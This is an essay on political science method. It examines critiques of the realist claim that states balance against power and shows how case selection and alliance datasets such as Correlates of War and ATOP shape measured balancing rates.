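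Vasquez had no objection in principle to attaching conditions to a proposition, and he suggested a way to recognise empty ones. Suppose that half the cases support a proposition and half contradict it. A scholar could call the states in the supporting half "prudent" and the rest "impaired," and then claim that prudent states balance. This would be relabelling unless the scholar could tell the two groups apart before seeing what the states did. Even then, the distinction would have to predict something correctly in other cases.

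Schweller did name a condition for bandwagoning. He expected it from great powers that wanted to change the existing order and faced no threat themselves, and Italy and Japan in the Second World War fit that description. But Vasquez pointed out that several of Schweller's other bandwagoners, including Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain during the Napoleonic wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Second World War, were under threat when they joined the stronger side. Those cases count against Waltz, but Schweller's condition does not explain them either.

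Asking when states balance is more useful than asking whether they do, but it abandons Waltz's proposition, at least as a claim about what individual states usually do, since Waltz's only conditions were anarchy and the wish to survive. Schweller's condition is also hard to code without circularity. A coder who identifies expansionist states by their allies will always find that expansionist states bandwagon. Legro and Moravcsik made the related complaint that Schweller relies mostly on states' aims to explain their behavior but offers no general theory of where those aims come from.

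### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Christensen and Snyder wanted to explain why threatened states make opposite mistakes. In a multipolar system, one with several great powers, a state may pass the buck, leaving others to confront the threat. Or it may chain-gang, committing itself unconditionally to a reckless ally because it believes the balance of power would collapse without that ally. The ally can then drag it into war. Waltz had recognised both dangers, but his theory gave no way to predict which would occur.

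Christensen and Snyder answered that it depends on whether leaders believe the attacker or the defender has the military advantage. If they think attacking is easier, they expect that an ally could fall within weeks, so they have to join the fighting at once. If they think defending is easier, they can let others do the early fighting and come in later. Christensen and Snyder described the alliances before 1914 as chain-ganging and the response to Hitler in the 1930s as buck-passing.

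Vasquez took this as an admission that states had failed to balance in one of the most important cases of the century. Britain, France and the Soviet Union lived under anarchy and wished to survive, so by Waltz's account they should have balanced. Vasquez also asked when traditional alliances were supposed to form. Waltz expects the two great powers in a bipolar system to balance mainly by arming, because there is no third great power to recruit. Christensen and Snyder expect chain-ganging or buck-passing in a multipolar system. Together, the two theories seem to leave no period in which states would balance through ordinary alliances.

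Vasquez also doubted that anyone could measure the new variable. Jack Levy had been unable to determine whether offence or defence had the advantage in particular periods, and leaders' beliefs about this are hardly easier to establish. In 1938 French commanders feared losing their air force within days, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, also feared German air power, so it is doubtful that leaders in the 1930s consistently trusted in defence. Vasquez added that Britain was slower to commit itself in 1914, when by the theory it should have been quick, than in 1939. James Morrow had noted another exception from the 1860s. Leaders then thought the offensive had the advantage, but threatened states did not chain-gang in the wars of 1866 and 1870.

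In *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, Christensen and Snyder (1997) defended their theory as an explanation of when each mistake occurs. They suggested easing the measurement problem by asking whether leaders expected a short war or a long one. They replied that Britain was slower to send troops in 1939 than in 1914, as one would expect of a government that trusted in defence. They accepted that the powers had reacted too weakly to Hitler, but rejected the claim that they had not balanced at all, arguing that Germany could not have lost if nobody had balanced.

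Vasquez explained why that last argument is a poor one. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the war after Germany and Japan attacked them. If fighting off an invader counts as balancing, an aggressor that keeps invading other states will always produce balancing, and the theory cannot be proved wrong.

However, Vasquez's examples from 1866 and 1870 count partly against his own charge. If Morrow was right about what leaders believed, the examples are evidence that Christensen and Snyder's hypothesis is mistaken, which shows that historical cases can contradict it. Their hypothesis comes closer to meeting Lakatos's standard than Walt's or Schweller's, because it ties the outcome to a belief that a historian could look for in war plans and cabinet papers without first knowing what the state did.

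The weakness of Christensen and Snyder's argument in 1990 was that they had illustrated it with only two cases. In 1997, Christensen further limited the prediction of chain-ganging to frontline states that did not think they were stronger than their opponent. Vasquez asked whether this new limit was a discovery or a repair to accommodate exceptions such as Britain in 1914, a question that only new cases could settle.

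### When every response fits

In 1994 the historian Paul Schroeder argued that European states from 1648 to 1945 mostly met threats in ways other than balancing. An exchange between Elman, Elman and Schroeder followed in *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995). Vasquez found some of his best evidence in the letter by Elman and Elman, who were critics of his.

The Elmans argued that Schroeder had confused Waltz's theory with neorealism, the broader approach to which it belongs. They said neorealists assume that states under anarchy look after themselves, act rationally and respond mainly to their external situation. Balancing fits those assumptions, but so do bandwagoning, hiding and what Schroeder called transcending, which means trying to remove a danger through law or institutions. For example, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law during a crisis in 1785 and tried to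 form a union of their own. Schroeder counted this against neorealism, but the Elmans thought these states were too weak to stop Austria or Prussia by force and had rationally tried something else. They wrote of most of his examples that "no evidence could be more compatible" with neorealism.

They also pointed out that some neorealists do not expect much balancing. Robert Gilpin, for instance, described world politics as a succession of dominant powers, which weaker states seldom challenge because they expect to lose. Waltz had allowed that balancing would sometimes fail, especially in multipolar systems, so the Elmans did not think the failures before the two world wars refuted him. But they conceded that Schroeder's broader finding, that states rarely balance, was a problem for Waltz's theory.

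Schroeder answered that the Elmans had claimed every tenable position for neorealism. He said that states by definition look after themselves, so no historian could ever find one that did otherwise. This protected neorealism from historical evidence but made it useless for explaining history. He repeated the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's remark "Not even wrong" about the Elmans' version, whereas he had attacked Waltz's theory because it made definite claims that could be false.

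Schroeder exaggerated a little. The Elmans had named some findings that would count against neorealism, including evidence that domestic politics generally shapes what states do more than external constraints do. Vasquez cites evidence of this kind. Deborah Larson argued that some leaders with weak domestic institutions bandwagon to stay in power, and Levy and Michael Barnett found that domestic needs often mattered more than foreign threats in the alliances of Egypt and other Third World states.

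But the Elmans also suggested that Waltz's theory might do better if scholars broadened "threat" to include rivals at home, much as David did with omnibalancing. Anyone who adopts that definition to count Larson's leaders as balancing abandons the test the Elmans proposed.

In their 1997 reply, Elman and Elman accused Vasquez of repeating Schroeder's mistake of equating neorealism with the proposition that balancing is common. Their distinction between the two is fair. Evidence that states seldom balance would be a problem for Waltz's theory, but it may not be for Gilpin's. However, if neorealism does not depend on frequent balancing, neorealists cannot cite the coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler as evidence for it.

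The Elmans also argued, again following Lakatos, that only a better theory can displace an existing one, so scholars should keep Waltz's until they have a replacement. Vasquez thought this would let a failed approach survive through inertia. A fundamentally mistaken approach such as alchemy will never produce an adequate theory, so critics may reasonably abandon it before they have an alternative. This dispute doesn't affect the measured rate of balancing, which can be low whether or not anyone has a better theory to explain it.

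Waltz was less accommodating than the Elmans. He called Schroeder's evidence "a melange of irrelevant diplomatic lore" and insisted that states faced with unbalanced power arm or find allies. His examples were the reactions to Charles I of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Vasquez replied that almost any drive for dominance would confirm this claim, since somebody always arms, finds an ally or fights back in the end.

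Vasquez instead proposed a minimum standard for balancing. Threatened states must move diplomatically to check the challenger with their own power, and they must prefer this to the other strategies open to them. By that standard, the Soviet Union did not balance when it made its pact with Hitler in 1939, regardless of what it did after Germany invaded in 1941. This is the most practical part of Vasquez's argument because coders can use the standard to identify both balancing and its absence. Waltz could still reply that his theory concerns the system as a whole, but then he cannot cite counts of individual states' choices as support.

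### Why balancing is a weak test of realism

Legro and Moravcsik agreed with much of Vasquez's analysis, but not with his assumption that balancing is a strong test of realism. Nearly every theory of international relations, they observed, predicts that states will ally against threats to their interests. "Why else would a rational government form a military alliance?" The theories differ over when states do so:

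- Realists expect balancing against power.
- Liberals, who trace what states want to their domestic politics and societies, expect it against aggressor states.
- Institutionalists expect it to take place within international institutions.
- Epistemic theorists, who stress shared beliefs, expect it when leaders think it will work.

Walt explains Western Europe's Cold War alliance with the United States, the stronger superpower, partly by fear of Soviet intentions, and counts this as a success for a realist theory. Legro and Moravcsik think this explanation favours realism's competitors, because liberal and epistemic theories emphasise perceived intentions.

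Legro and Moravcsik proposed keeping the word "realist" for theories that assume that states are rational, unified actors under anarchy, that their underlying goals are fixed and in conflict, and that the outcome of their bargaining depends on the material resources each side controls. They would apply such theories only where interests clash severely compared with the cost of coercion. This would rule out much recent work by self-described realists, but the remaining theories could fail a test. Five rejoinders followed, and Legro and Moravcsik complained that none directly challenged their central claim that recent realist explanations lacked theoretical limits.

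If they are right, even a careful count showing that 80% of threatened states balance would not establish that realism is true. The count would still help someone forecast whether states will unite against a danger, whichever theory explains it. A researcher who wants to choose between the theories needs cases in which the strongest state is not the most threatening one, because Waltz and Walt make opposite predictions only in those cases.

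### How the charge has held up

The argument continued on fairly friendly terms. Vasquez and Colin Elman co-edited *Realism and the Balancing of Power* (2003), which reprinted Christensen and Snyder's reply.

Vasquez's charge is stronger against the family of theories than against any one of them. Evidence could prove Waltz's proposition wrong, and Christensen and Snyder's too. It could also prove Walt's wrong, if researchers decide how to measure threat before they test it. Scholars go wrong when they treat these theories as interchangeable and credit realism with whichever one fits the evidence. Walt was correct that disagreement is not in itself a sign of degeneration, but each competing theory must still be one that evidence could prove wrong.

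Vasquez's view of the historical evidence has held up less well. Morgenthau, and Waltz when pressed, fell back on the claim that states balance against bids to dominate the system. Vasquez thought history seemed to contradict even this. Levy and Thompson's later study supports the narrower claim for states that threatened to dominate Europe, but not for the leading sea powers. Their distinction is close to the kind of revision Vasquez wanted, because it specifies which powers should provoke coalitions and can be tested well beyond the recent American case.

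Even a forecast can be too vague to test. In the 1990s Waltz predicted that American predominance would lead China, Japan or both to balance against the United States. China has since built up its armed forces, while Japan has remained an American ally. Waltz gave no deadline and did not say how much arming would count as balancing, so one reader can call the prediction a success because of China, another can call it half wrong because of Japan, and a third can say that Japan still has time.

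### Writing the test down first

To make the theory testable, researchers need to write down, before counting cases, which result would contradict it. For a claim about balancing, they have to state which actor the states should oppose, which actions qualify, how soon the states must act, and whether resistance after an invasion counts. They must also set the rate of balancing below which the claim fails.

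Of the ten invented states, four allied against the threatening power and two armed alone. If a researcher had written beforehand that most threatened states balance, that only alliances would count, and that a rate of half or less would refute the claim, the 40% rate would refute it. The researcher might then decide that arming should have counted too, which would raise the rate to 60%. There may be good reasons for that change, but these ten states prompted it, so the researcher would have to test the new definition on other states.

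## Choosing the cases: alliances formed or chances to form one

A researcher who has defined balancing and specified which result would refute the claim still needs a list of cases, which could be treaties, threatened states, wars or whole international systems. The count depends heavily on whether the list includes states that did nothing.

### Sixty threatened states

In an invented example, 60 states each face a threatening power. Twelve align against it, three align with it, and the other 45 declare neutrality, arm alone, or wait for others to act. A researcher who collects only alignments finds 15, of which 12 are balancing, and reports a balancing rate of 80%. One who starts from all the threatened states reports 20%, because 12 of the 60 balanced.

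A simple multiplication connects the two rates:

share of threatened states that balance = share that take a side × share of those taking a side that balance

In the example, 25% of the threatened states took sides and 80% of those balanced, so 20% of all the threatened states balanced. A sample of alliances shows only the 80% rate. If all 60 states had taken sides in the same proportion, 48 would have balanced, and the rate would be 80% both among states that took sides and among all threatened states. If only five had taken sides, four of them against the threat, the alliance sample would still show 80%, although only 7% of the threatened states would have balanced.

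Walt's Middle East count has this limitation, because he built it from alliances that states actually formed.

Such a count can still show whether balancing is more common than bandwagoning. Among these 60 states, balancers outnumber bandwagoners by four to one whichever denominator the researcher uses. American officials who feared that their allies would rush to Moscow needed that comparison. But someone trying to predict whether a particular state will join a coalition needs the 20% figure.

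The 45 would not necessarily have split four to one if something had forced them to choose. According to the introduction to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), balance-of-power theorists expect very weak states to hide or bandwagon, because they would add almost nothing to a coalition. They expect states near the rising power to balance more often than distant ones, because nearby states are its most likely victims and can fight from their own territory, while distant states would have to pay to move their forces. If they are right, the states in an alliance sample are stronger and closer to the danger than those missing from it.

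### One history, eight rates

Extending the example shows how much the unit matters. Suppose the 60 states are divided evenly among six regions, and the ten in each region face one rising power. The 12 balancers form three coalitions of four, each in a different region, while each of the three bandwagoners signs its own treaty with the power it fears. Every threat lasts ten years, and the coalitions exist only for the last five. Two of the rising powers go to war, each against a coalition. Five of the six rising powers fail to dominate their regions, three because coalitions stop them and two because of civil wars at home.

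| Unit | Balancing cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| State that took a side | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Alliance | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Threatened state | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| State-year | 60 of 600 | 10% |
| Pair of threatened states | 18 of 270 | 7% |
| War | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Region where a coalition formed | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Region where no power achieved domination | 5 of 6 | 83% |

If four states form a coalition against a threatening power and a fifth signs a treaty with that power, the balancing rate is 80% when we count states. It falls to 50% when we count alliances, because the coalition and the treaty each count once.

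A state-year is one state in one year. Sixty states under threat for ten years make 600 state-years, and the 12 balancers, each in a coalition for five years, account for 60 of them. Counting state-years distinguishes a state that allied in the first year of a threat from one that waited until the ninth, whereas a count of states treats them the same. However, the 600 state-years are not 600 separate decisions, because a treaty in force one year is usually still in force the next. A single long-lived alliance such as NATO can contribute hundreds of observations that result from a few choices.

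Each region contains 45 pairs of threatened states, and a coalition of four contains six pairs. The resulting 7% looks very low, but counting pairs can reveal cases that the other units hide, in which two states fear the same power and share a strong protector yet resist cooperating with each other. In *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, Byun (2021) examines France and West Germany between 1945 and 1965. He argues that the weaker of two threatened neighbours often delays cooperation because it expects much of a coalition's new strength to go into larger forces for the stronger one. France proposed a European army with German units in 1950, but its parliament rejected the treaty to create it in 1954. A coder who counts states can record France as balancing against the Soviet Union from 1949, when it helped to found NATO, but a coder who counts pairs would have to record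 years in which France and West Germany had a common enemy and no alliance.

The 100% rate for wars results from how the cases were selected. A rising power that everyone gives in to seldom has to fight, so a sample of wars tends to leave out cases where intimidation succeeded. For the same reason, the familiar coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler are weak evidence of how often states resist.

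### Deciding who had the chance

Counting opportunities includes the states that formed no alliance, which a count of alliances misses. But it requires researchers to judge which states were threatened, whereas they can look up treaties. If they treat a government's search for allies as the evidence that it felt threatened, every state they count as threatened will also count as having balanced.

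A rule fixed in advance avoids this. It might include every state within a certain distance of a power that holds a certain share of military strength. But the balancing rate depends on the rule. If a looser rule adds 40 distant states to the 60, and all of them stay out, the rate falls from 20% to 12%. If a stricter rule keeps only 20 close neighbours, 10 of which balanced, the rate rises to 50%.

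The researcher must also decide which actors count as states. Kaufman and his co-editors faced this problem in ancient systems, which included tribes, colonies, client kingdoms and a confederacy of Indian republics. They note that the problem persists, because a coder could treat Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon, as a separate actor, as part of the Lebanese state or as an instrument of Syria or Iran. Their rule of thumb is to include an actor if it behaved autonomously towards others, especially if it controlled armed force.

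That rule fits Waltz's proviso that states be free to choose, since a client king may have no choice of allies. But it can also hide bandwagoning. A king who submitted to Rome made a choice when he did so, then dropped off the list because he no longer acted for himself. A researcher who lists the independent states only at the end of a period will therefore overestimate the share that resisted.

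States' choices also depend on one another. If four states are enough to stop a rising power, the other six in the region have little reason to pay for another army. Economists call such protection a collective good because everyone enjoys it whether or not they contributed, and theorists of collective action expect states to supply too little of it. A low rate of balancing per state can therefore mean either that balancing failed or that it worked and most states left it to others.

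### Leading powers on land and at sea

Levy and Thompson start from the leading power and examine how the other great powers responded to it, so their data can include periods in which no coalition formed. Restricting the study to great powers also excludes most of the states too weak to affect the result, but it means the study can't show how small states behave.

They began with land powers in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005), which covers the European system from 1495 to 1999. As Fiammenghi reports in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), they concluded that continental powers provoked balancing once they held around one-third of the system's military resources.

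This threshold changes what counts as a missed opportunity. In a system of six equal great powers, each has about 17% of the total, and one that grows to 20% is the strongest but not close to dominating the rest. If nobody allies against it, a coder who counts every year with a leading power will record a failure to balance, while one who counts only hegemonic threats will leave those years out and probably find a higher rate of balancing in the same history.

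The 2010 study applied the question to leading sea powers, and its two main findings have different denominators. The first, that coalitions became fewer and smaller as the leader grew stronger, is based on opportunities to form a coalition, including those in which none formed. The second, that alliances with the leader were more frequent and larger than alliances against it, is based only on alliances that great powers formed.

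In a passage reproduced in *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a post on the blog American Power, Levy and Thompson give several reasons why a great power might ally with the leading sea power. The great power may want help against the dominant land power or another old rival, economic benefits from associating with the richest state, or a share of the spoils in a war it expects the sea power's side to win. When Austria allied with Britain against Napoleon, it used the same treaty to balance against the leading land power and align with the leading sea power. A high rate of alliance with sea powers therefore doesn't show a general taste for joining the strong, since some of these alliances are formed to balance against a land power.

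Fiammenghi declined to use the maritime data because Levy and Thompson's list of leading sea powers includes Portugal and the Netherlands. He thinks neither came close to being a hegemon, so nobody should have expected the other powers to unite against them. If he is right, those periods were not opportunities to balance, and including them lowers the maritime balancing rate. But his objection does not remove the contrast between land and sea, because Britain and the United States were also leading sea powers and are much stronger candidates for hegemony.

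David Blagden, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, questioned the explanation in an exchange with Levy and Thompson in *International Security*. According to his department's account, *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*, he argued that many of the differences they had found were due as much to leading sea powers being islands as to their focus on naval strength. An island state is hard to invade and has trouble invading others, whatever it spends on ships.

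Levy and Thompson (2010) offer a partial answer. They argue that states fear land powers because large armies can cross a frontier, seize territory and depose governments, while sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to invade. That could also be true of a sea power on the mainland. But an island can manage with a small army because it has no land frontier to guard, so for Britain, explanations based on sea power and on being an island mostly predict the same thing. The United States is not literally an island, but oceans separate it from the other great powers.

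To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs a leading sea power with strong neighbours on land, such as the seventeenth-century Netherlands. England and France attacked it together in 1672, under the agreement that Schweller codes as bandwagoning for profit. This alliance against a leading sea power with an exposed land frontier gives Blagden some support, though a single case is weak evidence. Fiammenghi would also exclude this case. The periods most useful for separating sea power from geography are those in which the leader was weakest.

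Blagden's other objection was that the count left out arms build-ups. Levy and Thompson accept in their 2010 article that great powers often balance against a dominant land power by building up their own forces, forming alliances or both, but they counted only the alliances. This omission could matter more at sea than on land, because a government that fears a foreign fleet may see more use in building ships than in signing a treaty with a state that has none. Germany, for example, built a large battle fleet before 1914 with Britain in mind. Adding build-ups might therefore narrow the gap between land and sea. It would not change the finding that great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, since that finding compares only alliances.

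### Whether states tried and whether it worked

Suppose state B is growing stronger and state A opposes it, while C, D and E stand aside. Many scholars would say balancing has not occurred, because three of the four states that could have balanced did not. Fiammenghi points out that others would call the balancing mechanism effective if A's effort alone was enough to restore a rough balance.

Fiammenghi thinks counting states is the wrong method for studying the system as a whole, because states differ so much in size. Whether Denmark or Saxony joined Napoleon had little effect on France's security, while the choices of Austria, Britain and Russia mattered a great deal. He compares counting balancers to judging a company by the number of goods it sold instead of by its profits. A researcher could partly meet this objection by weighting each state by its military strength. If four of ten states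 balance, and those four hold 70% of the strength in their region, the balancing rate is 40% by states and 70% by strength.

A weighted rate still measures effort, which may not match the outcome. In the table above, five of the six regions escaped domination, but only three did so because of a coalition. A coalition can also form and lose. Researchers who infer balancing from the absence of an empire will miss both possibilities.

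Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and the book by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth from the same project, use whole systems as their cases and examine both questions. Because scholars had developed balance-of-power theory to explain European history, the researchers tested it on evidence from elsewhere. The project produced eight case studies, which include:

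- Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE
- the Greek city-states and Persia
- the rise of Rome
- ancient India
- China before its unification
- the Americas before and after European conquest
- East Asia from 1300 to 1900

If balance-of-power theory holds everywhere, systems should normally contain two or more great powers of comparable strength, and no single power should dominate for long. Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases resulted in hegemony "over and over again." They treat hegemony as a matter of degree, measured by how much of the system one state controlled, because even Rome at its height had neighbours it did not rule.

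That result alone would have refuted the theory as a claim about outcomes. The researchers then looked at whether states had tried to balance, since a strong effort might have failed. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that could dominate the whole system. Under this rule, a small kingdom that allied with Assyria against a neighbour was bandwagoning, even if the neighbour was the more immediate threat. Walt would call the same alliance balancing if the neighbour was the main threat. The strict rule suits the project's purpose, because alliances against local enemies do not stop an empire, but it means that the project's rates cannot be compared with Walt's.

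The book's introduction describes several ways resistance can fail. Distant states leave the fighting to those on the frontier, and frontier states facing overwhelming force may submit in the hope of milder treatment. A rising power can buy off members of a coalition one at a time, or bribe officials inside a hostile state. Governments may also be unsure which power is the real danger. By resisting the old hegemon, they can clear the way for a new one, as sometimes happened to those who helped bring down an empire.

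Eight systems are a small sample, and scholars who look for balancing failures in ancient history may choose places famous for their empires. The book's concluding chapter tries to address this with a larger dataset that covers most of known international history and counts decades by the number of leading powers. This helps with the choice of systems, but it cannot show what states tried to do in each decade, because a decade with one dominant power may follow determined resistance or none.

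Separating effort from outcome has become one of the main ways of rescuing the theory. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which discusses his review of four books on the subject, Daniel Nexon concluded that the accumulated arguments and evidence had made the stronger versions untenable. A weak version remained defensible, but only without the connection between the mechanisms Waltz described and his predictions about the system. States might then feel pressure to balance without a balance resulting. Such a theory is harder to refute with a list of empires, but less useful for predicting whether resistance will succeed.

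### Fiammenghi's two thresholds

Fiammenghi argues that states respond differently to a moderately strong power than to an overwhelming one, whereas researchers who report a single rate of balancing assume that states respond to both in much the same way. He defines power as a state's share of the system's capabilities and security as its probability of survival, and asks how a state's security changes as its share grows from almost nothing.

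At first, more power makes the state safer. It becomes a more attractive ally and a more dangerous enemy, while its rivals still consider organising a coalition more trouble than the threat justifies.

The gains then shrink. The state's allies already feel protected, so they benefit less from each further increase in its strength and begin to worry about its control over them. Neutral states consider what would happen to them if the state won. Eventually the loss of some allies and the move of some neutrals to the other side outweigh whatever the state has added to its own forces. Fiammenghi calls this turning point the security threshold, beyond which growing stronger makes the state less safe. He contrasts Germany in 1887, secure at the centre of Bismarck's web of agreements, with Germany in 1905 or 1908, when it was much stronger and much less secure.

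If the state keeps growing anyway, it may reach what Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold, the point at which no coalition could defeat it. Resistance is then pointless, so its rivals bandwagon and its security rises again.

He places the security threshold at about one-third of military capabilities, the figure from Levy and Thompson's 2005 study. In principle the absolute threshold is 50%, because above that level all the other states together are weaker than the leader. He lowers it to about 45%, because coalitions always lose some strength when they combine their members' forces.

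If he is right, the overall rate depends on which powers a researcher includes. Suppose that states balance in 10% of opportunities when the leader's share of power is below one-third, 60% when it is between one-third and 45%, and 10% when it is higher. A sample of 100 opportunities, with 40 in the low range, 20 in the middle and 40 in the high range, gives 4 + 12 + 4 = 20 cases of balancing, a rate of 20%. A sample with 10, 80 and 10 gives 1 + 48 + 1 = 50 cases, a rate of 50%, even though states behave the same way within each range. Reporting a separate rate for each range would avoid the problem.

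These thresholds are rough, and Fiammenghi admits that the one-third figure, which comes from continental Europe, may look arbitrary. He also expects the threshold to be higher when there are only two great powers. He measures security as a state's probability of survival, which nobody can observe. He judges that France was very secure in 1739–40 and increasingly at risk in 1807, although it was far stronger in 1807. That is plausible, but it may reflect hindsight about Napoleon's defeat. A researcher applying the curve to new cases would need to estimate a state's security from what people knew at the time.

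He also uses terms differently from most other studies. When he says that bandwagoning prevails below the security threshold, he means that a state's growing strength leaves it safer on balance. A coder studying the same period might find that no state had joined the growing state.

Fiammenghi uses the curve to explain why no coalition formed against the United States. He thinks the Soviet Union kept American power roughly in check for decades, and that its sudden collapse left the United States above the absolute threshold, with other states too weak to do much about it. American aid also made Western Europe less inclined to resist. By his account, a coder who records every great power as failing to balance in each year after 1991 is counting years in which balancing could not have succeeded.

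Leaving those years out might be reasonable, but it would remove the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the claim that states balance. It would also depend on a small difference, because the American share of world military spending in 2004–05, a little over 47%, was barely above the threshold Fiammenghi estimated. A researcher who excludes hopeless cases should apply the same cut-off to the states that faced Rome and to those that resisted when they had no chance.

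## Choosing an alliance dataset: Correlates of War or ATOP

Once researchers have a list of threatened states, they need to know which of them formed alliances, with whom and when. Most get this information from one of two datasets, Correlates of War or Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP), rather than from the treaties themselves.

Both datasets contain written agreements made since the end of the Napoleonic Wars, but ATOP is much larger. Many statistical studies use a file with one row for each state's commitment to another state in a given year. In that format, the peacesciencer software package's *Correlates of War directed dyad-year alliance data* has 120,784 rows, and its *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) Project Data (v. 5.0)* has 272,046. Part of the difference is that ATOP covers a few more years. ATOP also includes some very large agreements that few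 people would call alliances.

### Correlates of War

J. David Singer founded the Correlates of War project at the University of Michigan in the 1960s to study statistically what precedes wars. He and Melvin Small published its first list of alliances in 1966 and updated it in *Formal Alliances, 1816-1965* (Small and Singer 1969). Douglas Gibler of the University of Alabama now maintains the list. The current version, 4.1, dates from April 2013 and lists 414 alliances between 1816 and 2012.

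The project's own page, *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, describes three classes of agreement:

- In a defence pact (Type I), the members must come to each other's aid militarily if a third party attacks.
- In a Type II pact, the members promise either to stay neutral if a partner is in a conflict (IIa) or not to use force against one another (IIb).
- In an entente (Type III), the members promise only to consult one another in a crisis or after an attack.

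A treaty with several promises is classed by its strongest one. If two states promise both to defend each other and to consult, the class shows only the defence pact. Version 4 partly fixed this by adding separate columns for the promises each member made. Coders can use those columns to recover the promise to consult, but older studies had only the classes.

Small and Singer ranked neutrality and non-aggression pacts above ententes, but conceded in a note that in the twentieth century an entente seemed to be a more serious commitment than a non-aggression pact.

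The numbering can also lead researchers to treat the classes as a scale. In 1999 Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter gave a defence pact 3 points and an entente 1 to measure how similar two states' sets of allies are. Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, reproduces their example of Germany and Russia in 1914. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two states score 0.4, or moderately similar, in the year they went to war with each other. The score is that high largely because neither had an alliance with Spain, Sweden or most of the other small states. When Signorino and Ritter gave more weight to stronger states, it fell to −0.46. Miller thinks alliance data can show whether two states had an agreement, but not how close they were.

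Small and Singer's exclusion rules matter as much as their alliance classes. They wanted to know whether alliances made war more likely, so they omitted any alliance that states signed during a war they were fighting, or in the three months before they entered it, unless the alliance outlasted the war. This makes sense for predicting wars, but it leaves a serious gap in a count of balancing, because many states ally against an aggressor only when fighting has begun or is about to begin.

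The 1969 rules also excluded one-sided guarantees, such as the 1951 treaty between the United States and Japan, because an alliance had to bind at least two states. They left out agreements that dealt only with bases, aid or training, and unratified treaties, such as the one for a European army that France rejected in 1954. Version 4 has a variable for treaties whose terms apply only to some members, so some of the 1969 rules may no longer hold.

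Version 3 also relied more firmly on treaty texts, both to identify alliances and to classify them, as Gibler and Sarkees (2004) explain in *Measuring Alliances*. Small and Singer had read the texts literally and turned to diplomatic historians when the wording was ambiguous. Relying on the texts makes the coding easier to check, but a treaty may be missing from the published record. For the years after 1945, Small and Singer used the United Nations' treaty register, and they cited a comparison that found a 23% gap between Canada's own treaty records and the Canadian treaties in the register.

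Small and Singer's article also shows how hard it is to get a single total. It puts the number of qualifying alliances between 1946 and 1965 at 62 in one place and 69 in another. The rows of a table that sorts the alliances by type of member add up to 80, because an alliance that includes both major and minor powers can appear in more than one row.

### ATOP

Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues built ATOP to record what allies promise each other. *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944* (Leeds, Ritter and colleagues 2002) introduced the first release, which contained 212 alliances. Judging from Small and Singer's percentages, the Correlates of War list had about 113 for 1816–1939. The comparison is rough because ATOP's figure also covers most of the Second World War.

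The current version of ATOP, 5.1, covers 1815 to 2018 and was last updated in August 2022, according to the Quality of Government Institute (QoG), a Swedish research centre that republishes the data. Under the definition QoG reproduces, an agreement qualifies if independent states formally undertake "to cooperate militarily in the face of potential or realized military conflict." Because the definition covers "realized" conflict, it includes treaties signed in wartime.

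ATOP's coders do not choose one class for each treaty. They answer yes or no to five questions:

- **Defence:** does the member promise active military support if someone attacks a partner's sovereignty or territory?
- **Offence:** does it promise active military support in any other circumstances?
- **Neutrality:** does it promise not to help a partner's adversary in a conflict?
- **Non-aggression:** does it promise not to use force against a partner, or to settle all their disputes peacefully?
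- **Consultation:** does it promise to confer with a partner in a crisis, with the aim of coordinating what they do?

The rules are strict about wording. According to QoG, a promise not to join "any coalition directed against the other party" is too vague to count as neutrality. QoG also specifies that respect for each other's sovereignty or a declaration of perpetual friendship is not enough to count as non-aggression, but a statement that relations will rest on "the principle of nonaggression" is. Two friendship treaties with almost the same political meaning can therefore be coded differently because of one phrase.

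Miller calculated how common each promise is in ATOP version 5.1. About 35% of alliances include a promise of defence, 16% neutrality and just over 10% offence, while 56% include non-aggression and 49% consultation. These shares add up to about 166%, so the average alliance includes about 1.7 of the promises. Defence pacts like NATO are a minority of the dataset. NATO is also unusually large, since 86% of ATOP's alliances have only two members.

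ATOP's separate code for offence is especially useful for counting bandwagoning for gain, because a state may join in a stronger power's conquests by promising to attack a third state. Correlates of War has no class for such a promise. But an offensive promise does not prove that a state was seeking gain, because ATOP applies this code even when the members want to preserve the status quo.

ATOP's full files also record conditions on the promises, such as a named adversary or a limit to one conflict. They help researchers decide whom an alliance is aimed at. Williams warns in *Alliances and War* that the simplified files in common statistical packages leave these conditions out.

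### Six Russian treaties

Russia has belonged to 157 alliances in ATOP, more than any other state, and France is second with 91. Miller lists the 12 Russian alliances in force at some point between 1850 and 1899, and six of them show how the two schemes differ. The last column of the table shows where each treaty would fall under the published Correlates of War classes and rules, based on ATOP's description.

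| Treaty | Promises in ATOP | Correlates of War class |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Prussia, February 1863 | Offence | No matching class |
| Russia and Germany, May 1873 | Defence | Defence pact |
| Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, June 1873 | Consultation | Entente |
| Russia and Germany, June 1887 | Neutrality, consultation | Neutrality pact |
| Russia and France, August 1891 | Consultation | Entente |
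| Russia and France, December 1893 | Defence | Defence pact |

ATOP records the 1863 agreement between Prussia and Russia as lasting 20 days. They made it while Russian troops were putting down an uprising in Poland, so the opponents were rebels rather than a state. A coder who treats every ATOP alliance as a response to a foreign threat will misread this one.

In the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, Germany and Russia promised neutrality and consultation. The Correlates of War classification records only the neutrality promise. A count restricted to defence pacts excludes the treaty, whichever dataset is used, although it was one of the main links in Bismarck's system.

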